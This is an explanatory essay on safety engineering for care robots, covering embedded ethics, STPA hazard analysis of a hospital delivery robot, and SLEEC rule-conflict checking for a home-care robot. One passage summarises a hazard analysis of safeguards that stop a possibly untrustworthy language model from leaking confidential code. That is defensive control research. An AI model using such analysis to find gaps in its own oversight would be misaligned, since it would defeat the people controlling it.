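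An advisory board takes only a few meetings a year. It can include people who would never take a job on the project, such as a patients' representative, and it can reasonably discuss large questions, like whether a robot should enter patients' rooms. However, its members know only what the team tells them. Engineers can remove a safeguard between meetings without thinking it worth mentioning, and developers can usually ignore the board's advice. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) recommends giving humanities and social science researchers formal roles in the core team, such as co-leading the project, instead of limiting them to advisory boards or short consultations. This is sensible advice for research projects, but it does not show how much boards miss.

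Specialists can also join the engineering team for months or years. The proposal *Embedded ethics* describes this as a continuing collaboration, with regular exchanges between ethicists and technical staff. It adds salary costs and takes up engineers' time while the specialists learn the technology, but they can catch problems that appear only in the team's daily work. In one project that Willem and colleagues describe, embedded researchers observed how neuroscientists worked with patients who were testing brain implants. The researchers noticed questions about the end of a trial that had not been fully considered, such as who maintains the implant, and identified who should help write an exit plan.

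An embedded specialist can also stop engineers from oversimplifying ideas they take from other fields, which Dobrosovestnova and colleagues call "borrowing". Roboticists studying culture, for example, often reduce it to nationality.

Embedding specialists in a team fails when they depend too much on the team's goodwill to risk offending it. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) recounts earlier projects in which social scientists felt unable to raise problems openly, or ended up producing documents to satisfy the laboratory's funders.

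Under joint ownership of requirements, people from different disciplines agree on each requirement that affects them, and none of them can change it alone. This is probably the best arrangement for exposing conflicts between requirements. In the hospital with the night patrol robot, for example, the privacy officers would have needed agreement from the people responsible for the fall alarm before introducing their video filter. This arrangement is slow, because small changes need a meeting and one stubborn person can block them. Joint owners may also settle on wording so vague that everyone can sign it.

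The Google workshops offer some support for putting agreements into the requirements. Lange and colleagues found signs of continued attention when teams wrote specific commitments into their product requirements or formal goals, but typically found little sign of it when workshops ended in general discussion. However, they were studying their own programme, the teams had volunteered, and they did not formally measure outcomes. The teams that wrote down their commitments may also have cared more to begin with.

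### Four years with a care robot

Breuer and colleagues took part in Responsible Robotics, a project at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Vienna from 2020 to 2024. They joined a group of 19 junior researchers and six supervisors developing GARMI, a humanoid robot for the care of older people. Their team had one or two researchers from each of four fields: ethics, law, robotics, and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. Its two roboticists also belonged to the GARMI group and could explain each side to the other.

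The embedded researchers met weekly, interviewed the GARMI engineers and attended their planning meetings. They also worked together on small tasks, such as a trade fair stand and a four-day course for 20 students, mainly to get to know one another. Most of them knew little about healthcare at first, so they also interviewed nurses and doctors.

The social scientists criticised how the engineers consulted care workers. The engineers asked for feedback but spent much of each session showing videos, telling participants there was nothing to fear and teaching them to operate a robot arm. These sessions could make people more willing to accept a robot, but they left nurses little time to explain what was wrong with it. The social scientists organised a workshop where three roboticists and three nursing experts built Lego models together and discussed what values should guide the design.

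Later, team members from all four disciplines designed focus groups with health workers and members of the public. The public groups were less useful for the design than the team had hoped, because participants kept changing the subject to superintelligence and robots that replace nurses entirely.

The clearest change to the robot was a data recorder. The ethicists had been working on responsibility as a philosophical concept, and the lawyers raised the more immediate question of how to hold anyone accountable if the robot hurt someone. That would require reconstructing events, so the engineers proposed a recorder. The focus groups then persuaded the team that people without technical training should be able to understand the recording, so the team added a tool that displays it visually. This allowed nurses and older users to take part in an investigation that would otherwise have depended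 on technical experts.

Investigators want the recorder to keep as much data as possible, but keeping little better protects privacy. The team chose to store a minimum of data under strict security. No one will know whether that minimum is enough until someone has to investigate an accident.

Breuer and colleagues were describing their own work and had no comparison project. The engineers might have built a recorder anyway, since aircraft have carried them for decades, but they might not have thought to make it readable for nurses. The influence on people's thinking was strongest within the embedded team. Breuer and colleagues report what they call "tentative" evidence that training in another field's methods can shift what researchers pay attention to. They report no accident that the recorder helped to explain, and no case in which the team stopped two safeguards from conflicting.

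As their doctorates advanced, junior researchers found it harder to make time for joint projects, because their degrees depended on expertise in their own subjects.

### A first working session

Most developers cannot spend four years on this, but a first comparison of safeguards might take only a day. Each discipline lists its safeguards, the harm each one prevents, what must be true of the rest of the system for it to work, and who may change it. The table shows four entries for a hypothetical robot that delivers medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. The first is a protective stop, an automatic halt when a person comes too close or the robot detects a fault.

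| Safeguard | Listed by | Harm it prevents | What it assumes | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt when a person comes within one metre | Engineers | The robot hits someone | People will move away, and a delay will hurt nobody | Robot safety engineer, after new tests |
| Keep the drawer locked until a nurse on the destination ward scans a badge | Lawyers | Someone steals medicine or gives it to the wrong patient | The robot will reach the ward | Chief pharmacist |
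| Make no spoken announcements from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Social scientists | Patients lose sleep | People will see the robot coming | Ward managers |
| Delete camera images after one hour | Ethicists | Strangers see patients undressed | Staff will report any collision within the hour | Privacy officer |

The group then takes each assumption and asks whether any other safeguard could make it false. Four entries require 12 checks, but 30 would require 870, so a larger project should start with safeguards that operate in the same place or depend on the same people.

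The first two entries conflict. If visitors crowd around the robot in a corridor, it halts, and the drawer stays locked because the robot has not reached the ward. A nurse who urgently needs the medicine can be standing next to the robot and still be unable to get it out. The engineers could not have changed the lock, and the chief pharmacist may not have known that the robot could get stuck. Once they have both seen the problem, the pharmacist could let two nurses open the drawer anywhere by scanning their badges together. That would make theft slightly easier, but the hospital would be making the trade-off knowingly.

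The night rule could cause more halts because people who do not hear the robot may step in front of it. The deletion rule also needs attention because a patient the robot bumps at 2 a.m. may not mention it until breakfast.

The assumptions column is the hardest to fill in, because people rarely notice what they take for granted. *ADMIRE* (Manzeschke, Assadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for bringing out a development team's unstated ideas about people and machines. Team members can start more simply by saying what they trained in and how they view the project, as Axelsson, Gunes and colleagues (2025) do in *Who Owns The Robot?*, a study of robots meant to improve wellbeing.

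It also helps if people write their entries before anyone speaks. In one workshop described by Lange and colleagues, a senior manager dominated the discussion and the junior staff stayed mostly silent. The facilitators then started collecting written answers first and inviting junior members by name to speak. By the afternoon, the junior engineers were challenging him. Lange and colleagues recommend groups of 8 to 16 because they found that commitments tended to be more superficial in groups of 20 or more.

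### The case for keeping disciplines apart

Specialists are useful because they have spent years on one subject. A brake engineer who learns to run focus groups has less time for engineering and may run them badly. Willem and colleagues advise researchers against using interviews, observation and similar methods without training in them.

Computer scientists can also take up ethical and social concerns without working in a mixed team. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus and Gilardi, 2025) analysed more than 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Interdisciplinary teams were still more likely to do research on these concerns, but teams of only computer scientists produced a growing share of it. Like Roytburg and Miller's study, this one examined papers rather than products.

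Separation also makes accountability clearer. If a robot's protective stop has one owner, everyone knows whom to ask after a collision, whereas five owners can each blame the others. Facilitators at Google sometimes heard engineers pass ethical questions to someone else with remarks such as "legal would need to weigh in".

The most serious worry is that people who work together stop criticising each other. Lange and colleagues found that teams whose members worked well together sometimes had less thorough ethical discussions because they agreed too quickly. They also warn that an ethicist who wins engineers over by presenting ethics as good for the product may lose the ability to question it. The World Economic Forum's *Designing AI for humanity*, an opinion article, argues that disciplines should keep challenging one another. Uber's remedies after the Tempe crash included a separate safety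 department, which is consistent with this worry.

These are good arguments for keeping judgement separate, but a developer can do that and still share information. Everyone on the project can read the safeguard table, while each entry has one named owner who is responsible for it. Before changing an entry, the owner has to tell the owners of any safeguards that the change could affect. Owners then need to agree only where their safeguards interact, as the protective stop and the medicine drawer do.

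A reviewer who took no part in the design should see the table, the test results and any written objections, including those the team overruled. The reviewer should report to someone outside the project and have the power to delay the launch, but not to redesign the robot. Neither the Munich project nor the Google workshops tested this arrangement, so the argument for it is based on the failures reported from both.

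Funding also affects how freely embedded researchers can criticise a project. In Munich, they did not depend on the GARMI group for funding, and their grant paid each discipline separately in equal shares. They could therefore criticise the engineers' sessions with care workers without risking their salaries. But they later helped design the data recorder, so someone else should judge whether it works. A hospital that cannot afford an outside reviewer could exchange reviewers with another hospital, as long as the reviewers see the table early enough to understand the robot before they judge it.

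## Mapping the whole system and its safeguards

A table of safeguards is only as reliable as the assumptions listed in it, and people list those from memory. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, gives them a procedure to follow instead of relying on memory. The team maps who or what controls each part of the system, and with what information, then checks the map command by command.

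STPA is based on Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments hit someone. Engineers try to break the chain, perhaps with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system's behaviour within safe limits. A broken part can cause that, but so can missing information or a command that would have been right in another situation. Leveson counts regulation, insurance, workplace culture and the courts among the things that keep behaviour within limits, alongside interlocks and software, so legal and engineering safeguards can go on the same map.

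### Losses, boundary and hazards

Take the hospital's medicine delivery robot again, with its protective stop at one metre. Suppose the hospital adds three more safeguards:

- A remote operator in another building watches through the robot's camera and moves the robot when it gets stuck.
- A privacy filter, like the one on the night patrol robot, erases human figures from the video before it leaves the robot.
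- A consent prompt on the robot's screen asks for the patient's permission before the robot sends any video that shows the inside of a patient's room.

The team begins STPA by agreeing on the losses it wants to prevent. A loss can involve anything the system's stakeholders value, including privacy. For this robot, the team might list an injury or death, a patient going without medicine, and a stranger seeing a patient undressed.

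Next, the team draws a boundary around the parts the designers can control to some extent. The robot, its software, the operator and the operator's instructions are inside the boundary. Visitors are outside it because the designers cannot decide where they stand.

The team then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten at most and avoiding the word "unsafe", which would make the definition circular. "The camera fails" does not belong on the list, because it describes one part and is only a possible cause. The delivery robot has four hazards:

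- It moves while a person is in its path.
- It blocks a route that staff need in an emergency.
- It delivers medicine too late.
- It sends out recognisable pictures of a patient without permission.

The hospital can restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "the robot must not move while a person is in its path" or "the robot must not block a route that staff need in an emergency". These two constraints conflict if the robot halts in a doorway because a resuscitation team is running towards it. Cruise and Waymo faced the same choice between stopping and clearing the way. The hospital has found this conflict before buying anything, though it doesn't have to resolve it yet.

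### The control structure

The second step is to draw the map, which Leveson and Thomas call a control structure. It consists of loops in which a controller (a person, organisation or device) makes decisions about a controlled process. The controller sends the process control actions, which are commands or limits, and receives feedback about what happened. It uses this feedback to form a process model, its picture of the current situation, which may be wrong. It then chooses an action to suit that picture. Software does this with an algorithm, while people rely on training, procedures and experience.

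Thomas (2024) applies these terms to a lander like the Mars Polar Lander. The false touchdown signal was the feedback, and it gave the computer a process model in which the spacecraft was already on the ground. The computer then switched off the engines, which would have been the correct decision if the spacecraft had landed.

The delivery robot has several loops that share parts. In the table, "creep" is a command that moves the robot slowly forward while the operator holds down a button, even during a protective stop.

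| Controller | Controlled process | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's manager | Remote operator | Instructions, shifts | Incident reports |
| Remote operator | Wheels | Creep, halt | Video, after the filter and the prompt; a message reading "obstacle" |
| Navigation software | Wheels | Drive, steer | Position and speed |
| Protective stop | Wheels | Halt | Distance to the nearest object, from a laser scanner |
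| Privacy filter | Video | Erase human figures | Unfiltered camera picture |
| Consent prompt | Video | Send or block | The patient's tap on the screen |

Analysts usually draw this as a diagram with the most authority at the top, arrows pointing down for commands and arrows pointing up for feedback. A downward arrow means only that a controller can give a command. The command may not be received or followed, since radio links drop out and people ignore instructions.

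Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, and here it exposes two. First, three controllers command the wheels, so the designers need a rule for which one takes priority. Second, the operator sees the corridor only through two other safeguards, each of which can remove what the operator needs to see. Uber's test car had a similar gap in its feedback, because the software delayed braking for a second without alerting the person who was supposed to take over.

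Having several controllers for one process can speed up reactions. If any of three people can halt a machine, nobody has to wait for a superior. But each may assume that another will act, or they may give opposite commands. A single chain of command makes it clearer who is responsible, but it slows reactions.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the team looks for situations in which each command on the map would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call such a command an unsafe control action. They distinguish four types, which they say cover every possibility. The operator's creep command can go wrong in all four ways.

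| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not use creep while the robot blocks a resuscitation team and the way ahead is clear | Blocked route |
| Given | The operator uses creep while someone is lying in front of the robot | Moving with a person in its path |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator uses creep before a visitor has stepped aside | Moving with a person in its path |
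| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator releases the button before the robot has cleared the doorway | Blocked route |

Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the situation and the hazard. The situation matters most, because designers would never have included a command that was always dangerous. It must describe actual conditions rather than the operator's beliefs. "The operator uses creep while wrongly thinking the corridor is empty" mixes the unsafe action with its cause, which belongs in a later step of the analysis.

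The same exercise works on safeguards that look harmless. The privacy filter has one command, which is to erase human figures. The team asks when giving that command would lead to a hazard, and one answer is "while the operator is deciding whether to move the robot". The night patrol robot's filter and alarm conflicted in the same way, but here the team finds the problem by going through a list of commands.

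Under Leveson and Thomas's method, the operator's errors stay on the list of unsafe actions even if the protective stop would catch them, because an existing safeguard may not work in the worst case. On this robot, the protective stop can't be relied on anyway, because creep overrides it.

Finally, the team turns each entry into a requirement for one controller. For example, the operator must not use creep while someone is lying in front of the robot. The team then has to ask how the operator would know that someone is there.

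### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the team answers such questions by working backwards from each unsafe action to its causes. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad procedure, obeyed a bad command from someone else, or had an inaccurate model of the situation. The team also considers correct commands that have no effect, for example because the robot has lost its radio link in a lift. Leveson and Thomas want the result written as a short narrative, because a list of causes such as "sensor failure" doesn't show how they combine.

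In one such story, a patient on her way to the bathroom at 3 a.m. falls in the corridor in front of the robot. The protective stop halts the robot, and the operator receives the message "obstacle". The robot has already stopped for four laundry bags that night. Because the filter has erased the patient from the video, the operator sees an empty floor, assumes this is another false alarm, and holds down the creep button, which drives the robot into her.

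All three safeguards, including the operator's override, worked as their designers intended. A team using only the safeguard table could also have found this collision, but only if someone had remembered to write down that the override relies on seeing people. The map has a feedback column, so a team filling it in has to consider what the override relies on.

The team could remove the override so that the protective stop always takes priority. But then resuscitation staff crowding around the robot would keep it stuck in the doorway, since each person within a metre would halt it again. Keeping the override means relying on video that shows none of them, so neither rule works while the filter removes people from the video.

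A better filter would replace each person with a plain grey outline. The operator could then see that somebody is on the floor without seeing her face or nightclothes. In a single room the operator might still guess who she is, so she would lose a little privacy. Another solution is a handle that lets staff release the brakes and push the robot aside, since the people next to the robot have the best view of what is around it.

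The consent prompt causes a different problem. Suppose a patient falls just inside her room while the robot is in the doorway. She cannot reach the screen, so her silence counts as a refusal, and the prompt cuts off the video feedback the operator depends on. The operator must then choose between moving the robot without seeing where it is going and leaving it in the way of anyone coming to help. The remedy is an exception for emergencies. Lawyers and ethicists would have to word it, and software can then check it against the other rules.

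Beginners tend to find this last step hard. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for the stories, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

### STPA on three AI projects

The robot's filter and prompt behave in fixed ways, but many AI systems learn from data and can change after launch. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three real cases to see how the method would need to change, and uses the results to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

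The first case was a warning system for late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in premature babies at a Dutch hospital. It uses linear regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, and was running in the background for research, without doctors acting on its warnings. The second was a Canadian project to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas using reinforcement learning, in which software improves its decisions by trial and error. In the third, artists used text-to-image generators to make storyboards for videos.

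The lead author did the analyses, and the other two reviewed them. For sepsis, the lead author met the developers but relied mainly on a published article. The insulin analysis used meetings with two reinforcement learning researchers. These took place monthly for eight months according to the paper, but every two weeks from February to August 2023 according to its supplement. The storyboard analysis used eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. In each case the lead author drew three boundaries, for example to separate preparing the data from using the finished system. This gave nine maps in total. Each storyboard map took 10 to 12 hours to analyse.

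In the sepsis case, one hazard was that the doctor would diagnose the infection too late. The warning system is meant to prevent this but could contribute to it, because doctors who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore its warnings. In the insulin case, one hazard was a larger dose than the patient needs, which a faulty glucose reading could cause. On the map, there was no direct feedback from the patient to the pump or the dosing software, so a patient who felt faint would have no way to correct the dose.

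In the storyboard case, one hazard was that the system could fail to generate an image. Developers put filters before and after the image generator to block sexual or otherwise harmful content. If they reuse a filter setting from another product, the filter may have the side effect of rejecting an artist's legitimate request.

Rismani and colleagues made their largest changes at the start of the method. They sorted losses by whether they affect safety, performance, or people's social position or rights, such as a loss of privacy or diversity. They also drew boundaries around the work of building and using a model, because developers control their data and design choices but have little control over what the model learns from them.

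A component's role on the map depends on how people use it. The sepsis alarm is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it, even though the software is identical. A hospital could make this change with a memo, and testing the software would not reveal it.

The search for unsafe control actions needed little change. For the final step, Rismani and colleagues added scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change a model's abilities, and its safeguards no longer suit it. They call these scenarios unique to AI, which seems too strong. Leveson and Thomas already list control algorithms that become inadequate over time, and count harms such as leaked information as losses. PHASE is useful mainly for prompting analysts to look for these problems in AI projects.

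The storyboard maps come closest to showing a disciplinary silo. They include one team that sets ethical and safety requirements for the filters and another that builds the product. The product team may launch with old filters if the requirements arrive late, and the requirements team has to guess who will use the product if the product team doesn't explain. A hospital could likewise add its privacy officers and robot engineers to the map and check whether any information passes between them.

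But a missing arrow only shows where to start looking for problems. Rismani and colleagues assumed part of the team structure, and their scenarios describe possible failures rather than actual accidents.

### Who judged the benefit?

Much of the evidence for STPA comes from people who developed it or chose to use it. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, while costing less. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the accident's cause. These comparisons are a good test because the analysts could not rely on hindsight. However, their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of citing the individual studies, so readers cannot easily check how fair the comparisons were.

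*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers at Google worked part-time for five months on a pilot. By Google's account, they found defects, and doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that estimate is right, the small effort was well worth it. But Google was judging its own pilot in hindsight, and the pilot examined the reliability of a service, so the result may not carry over to robots near patients.

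Mylius also applied STPA to advanced AI. The hypothetical system was an AI company that lets a language model that might not be trustworthy work on confidential code, with safeguards to keep the code from leaking. At the time, the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius concluded that STPA could find causes that less structured methods may miss. However, Mylius both did the analysis and judged its benefit, and followed only one of 18 hazards in detail.

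A more convincing test would be to give the same robot to several teams, some using STPA and some using only a safeguard table, and have outsiders count the real collisions each team finds.

### When to use another method

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s to examine a system one part at a time. The analyst lists how each part can fail, what would happen next, and often how likely and how serious that is. For the delivery robot, one entry might be that the laser scanner stops detecting people, so the protective stop does not trigger. The remedy could be a second scanner, or a circuit that halts the robot when the first one stops responding.

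FMEA works well for brakes, batteries and other parts that wear out, especially if the manufacturer has records of how often they fail. It works less well for the privacy filter. An analyst would list "fails to erase a person" as a failure, but would have no reason to list "erases a person", because that is the filter's job. The analysis would therefore miss the collision in the corridor.

FMEA also needs a fairly detailed design, whereas a team can begin STPA with a rough idea of who will control what. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70–90% of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage. The figure is old, but a hospital can change a privacy filter more cheaply before it signs the contract than after.

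The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts with how people work on an ordinary day. The analyst divides the work into activities and describes six aspects of each: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what controls it, and how much time it has. The output of one activity may be the input or resource of another. The analyst then looks at how each activity normally varies and whether several small variations could reinforce one another, an effect the method calls resonance.

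Suppose a pharmacist double-checks a prescription and loads the robot ten minutes late. A cleaner has parked a trolley in the corridor, so the robot takes the longer route. The nurses start their shift handover a little early because the ward is quiet. The robot arrives during the handover, nobody comes to unlock the drawer, and a patient waits an hour for a painkiller. Each person did something normal and sensible, and no single command was clearly wrong.

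FRAM would be more useful to a hospital once the robot has been running for a while, because the analyst has to interview staff and watch them work. It suits problems that come and go without an obvious cause. STPA suits a new design in which software and people give commands, particularly if several safeguards share a process or a source of information. For the delivery robot, the manufacturer could use FMEA on the parts while the hospital used STPA on the combined system. The hospital could leave FRAM until deliveries started going wrong for no apparent reason.

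### What the map leaves out

STPA gives no probabilities. An analysis of the delivery robot could easily produce dozens of loss scenarios, and a hospital with money for three repairs would not learn from it which accidents are most likely. The hospital can rank the scenarios by how serious the loss would be, since each is linked to a specific loss, but a serious loss may also be extremely rare.

Leveson and Thomas reply that nobody can calculate meaningful probabilities for software and human decisions before a system exists, and that false precision leads people to dismiss real hazards. They cite the aircraft battery whose smoke the ventilation system failed to remove. The manufacturer had estimated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. This is a good reason to distrust some estimates, but numbers are still needed, and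 some can be measured directly. A hospital can find out how often its robot stops for laundry bags by counting the stops for a month.

The result also depends on who draws the map. In the sepsis case, Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents off the map of clinical use to keep it simple, although they thought both would probably be involved. A nurse might have mentioned that she, not the doctor, hears the alarm first. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts, preferably from different backgrounds, work separately and then compare their lists. Some mistakes matter less. For example, Leveson and Thomas expect the team to find the same problem in the next step even if an analyst labels a command as feedback.

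The map's arrows for commands and feedback poorly describe a nurse and a patient deciding something together. The map also does not normally show physical distance, which matters a great deal for a robot. The team should keep a floor plan beside it, because only the floor plan would show that the robot waits for the lift in front of a fire door.

STPA also relies on people agreeing on which losses count. For aircraft this is rarely difficult, since nobody wants a crash. With the delivery robot, a privacy officer may find it acceptable for a stranger to see a grey outline of a fallen patient, but a patient who values her privacy more may not. The team can list both her injury and her exposure as losses, and the map will show where preventing one makes the other more likely, but not how to choose between them.

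## Checking ethical, legal and safety rules against each other in a care robot

The hospital's consent prompt needs an exception for emergencies, but that exception may conflict with a rule someone else wrote. Software can search for such conflicts if engineers, lawyers and ethicists write their rules in the same form. One form is the SLEEC rule, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements it can express.

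In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the approach on ALMI, a prototype home-care robot that is mobile and has an arm. ALMI supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments by helping her cook a simple pasta dish and calling for help if there is a fire or if she is lying on the floor. The developers defined these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

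### From a principle to a rule

The team first lists what the robot can detect and do. Some of these capabilities raise concerns, such as a camera that detects falls but also films the user at home. The team includes others because a principle requires them. For example, if a robot can tell that someone is unwell, a duty of care implies that it also needs a way to fetch help.

Next, the team chooses a measurable stand-in for each value, because a robot cannot measure autonomy or dignity directly. ALMI's stand-in for autonomy is the user's assent to a call for help, which the robot checks through voice recognition.

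The team then writes the rules. Each rule has a trigger and a response, often with a deadline. A rule may also have defeaters, which are "unless" clauses that suspend the rule or replace its response in stated circumstances. Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules for ALMI.

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal rule | The user's mealtime arrives | Tell her within 10 minutes | Unless she is busy: remind her later |
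| Smoke rule | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| Fall rule | Someone is lying on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | Unless she does not assent: do not call for 4 minutes |

If a rule requires a capability that the robot lacks, the team has to add the capability or rewrite the rule. If neither is possible, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the robot. They count this as a good outcome because it keeps a harmful machine out of people's homes.

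A rule containing "unless" does not specify what happens when the exception applies. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". This means that Ana attends if she is not in Rome, but she might still attend remotely if she is. A defeater should therefore specify what the robot does instead.

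The order of the defeaters matters too. In an example that Troquard and colleagues take from earlier work by Beverley Townsend and others, a nursing-home robot opens the curtains when the user asks, with two exceptions. If she is undressed, the robot keeps them closed and tells her why. If she is highly distressed, it opens them. Troquard and colleagues treat the second exception as an exception to the first, so it applies only if she is undressed. If someone editing the rule swapped the two by mistake, the robot would open the curtains when the user was calm but undressed, and keep them closed when she was distressed but dressed.

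### When a refusal meets a smoke alarm

The smoke rule and the fall rule each seem reasonable, but sometimes the robot cannot obey both. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and tells the robot not to call anyone. The fall rule in Calinescu and colleagues' table then bans calls until minute 4, although they describe a three-minute ban in the text.

Using the table's figure, suppose the smoke alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall. The smoke rule then requires a call between minute *s* and minute *s* + 2. The robot can obey both rules only if this period extends past the end of the ban at minute 4, so *s* must be greater than 2. If the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, the robot cannot obey both rules.

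Calinescu and colleagues say that the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes, but this does not follow from either length of ban. With a three-minute ban, the conflict would arise only if the alarm sounded in the first minute.

An alarm three minutes after the fall causes no strict conflict, because the robot can call between minutes 4 and 5. But the robot has to wait a minute during a possible fire, and a conflict checker would not report this delay because it breaks no rule.

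The rules can also conflict when the alarm sounds before the fall. The smoke rule gives the robot two minutes to call. If it calls at once, it has met the rule before the ban begins. But if the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not called by then, the ban covers the 30 seconds it has left. The same problem arises with any alarm in the two minutes before the fall if the robot has not called when the fall happens.

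In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) call this a situational conflict. The robot has broken no rule so far, but it will break one whatever it does from now on. People reading the rules one at a time would probably miss the conflict, because it depends on the timing of two unrelated events.

### The person who cannot answer

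The fall rule also fails when the person is unconscious. She cannot assent, so the robot treats her as if she had refused, and the rule bans it from calling for help.

Calinescu and colleagues say that under these rules the robot can never call for help when a person is unresponsive. As their table words the rules, the ban ends after four minutes, so the robot could call at minute 5. But no rule requires it to, and it might never call.

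Rewriting the defeater repairs both faults. The revised ban applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent, and it lasts one minute instead of four. The robot therefore needs a new ability to tell whether the user is responsive. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use its perception software to check for a response.

The repair helps an unconscious person, but it may still fail someone who is awake and confused. A person who has had a stroke might turn her head and groan but be unable to consent. If the robot counts her as responsive, the ban stops it from calling for help. A simpler solution would be to apply the ban only when someone explicitly refuses, since the original condition treats silence as refusal. The robot would sometimes miss a mumbled refusal and call an unwanted ambulance, but that is usually less harmful than leaving a stroke patient on the floor.

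The shorter ban removes most, but not all, of the conflict with the smoke rule. The table assumes the user falls at 0:00, responds, and refuses a call.

| Smoke alarm sounds | Call due by | With a four-minute ban | With a one-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds before the fall, no call yet | 0:30 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 30 seconds before the fall, no call yet | 1:30 | Impossible | Possible after 1:00 |
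| 90 seconds after the fall | 3:30 | Impossible | Possible at once |
| 3 minutes after the fall | 5:00 | Possible after 4:00 | Possible at once |

The case in the first row could happen if the robot is slow to react. Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design in which the robot keeps fetching ingredients before it responds to an emergency.

The shorter ban also gives less weight to the user's refusal when there is no fire. Someone who falls often and knows she can get up by herself may need more than a minute to do it. The robot originally had to respect her refusal for four minutes, but under the revised rule it may call for help after one.

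An exception for fire would protect her refusal better, because the four-minute ban could stay in force unless there was smoke. The team needs a priority rule under which smoke cancels a ban that has already started. Adding "unless the smoke alarm is sounding" to the fall rule would not be enough, because in the language Feng and colleagues define, software checks a rule's conditions only when the rule is triggered. The clause would not cover an alarm that began a minute after she fell. For the same reason, a user who refused at first and then changed her mind could not lift the ban.

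The control software that Calinescu and colleagues describe for ALMI gives a smoke alarm priority over the ban. If the software works, the team didn't need to shorten the ban to deal with fires. But the written rules omit this priority, so an ethicist who reviewed only those rules would not know about it.

The team could also give the robot separate calls for the fire service and for medical help. The user's refusal would then apply only to medical help, so the two rules would no longer conflict. Software can check the result only after people decide, based on their values, whether a fire should override her refusal.

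### Four faults that software can find

Programs that check SLEEC rules look for four faults:

- A conflict means that the robot cannot obey all of its rules, either ever or in some particular situation.
- Redundancy means that the team could delete a rule without allowing the robot to do anything new.
- Insufficiency means that the robot could obey every rule and still do something that the team wants to prevent.
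- Over-restrictiveness means that the rules prevent the robot from doing something it is supposed to do.

Removing a redundant rule can create a hazard later. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. A second requires it to signal that it will open them, with the same exception, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules make the first redundant. But if the team deletes the first rule and someone later changes 20 minutes to 40, no rule enforces the 30-minute limit. If the first rule came from a lawyer and the other two from engineers, the engineers might not know that the limit mattered. The team should at least record why each deleted rule existed.

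The SLEEC-TK toolkit compares rules two at a time to find conflicts and redundancies. It translates each pair into a notation for sequences of events, in which a "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker then goes through the possible sequences to check whether the two rules can always hold together.

The other program, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the entire rule set into a logical formula and uses satisfiability checking to determine whether any possible timeline makes the formula true. To test for over-restrictiveness, the team adds a statement about something the robot should be able to do, such as calling for an unresponsive person. If no timeline satisfies the expanded formula, the software can use the proof to identify the clauses responsible. To test for insufficiency, the team adds a statement about something that should never happen. If a timeline satisfies that formula, the software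 displays it as an example of what could go wrong.

Checking the whole set matters because three rules can conflict even if every pair is compatible. Feng and colleagues describe one rule that requires a robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another that requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. Suppose the team adds a third rule, that the robot must stay with the user for 30 minutes after the fall. The robot could obey the first two by calling and leaving, the first and third by calling and staying, or the second and third by staying without calling. But it cannot obey all three, because the first two together require it to leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

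LEGOS-SLEEC does not find every conflict either. Feng and colleagues say it misses some situational conflicts in which no rule directly blocks another rule's response, so a check that finds no conflicts is reassuring but does not prove there are none.

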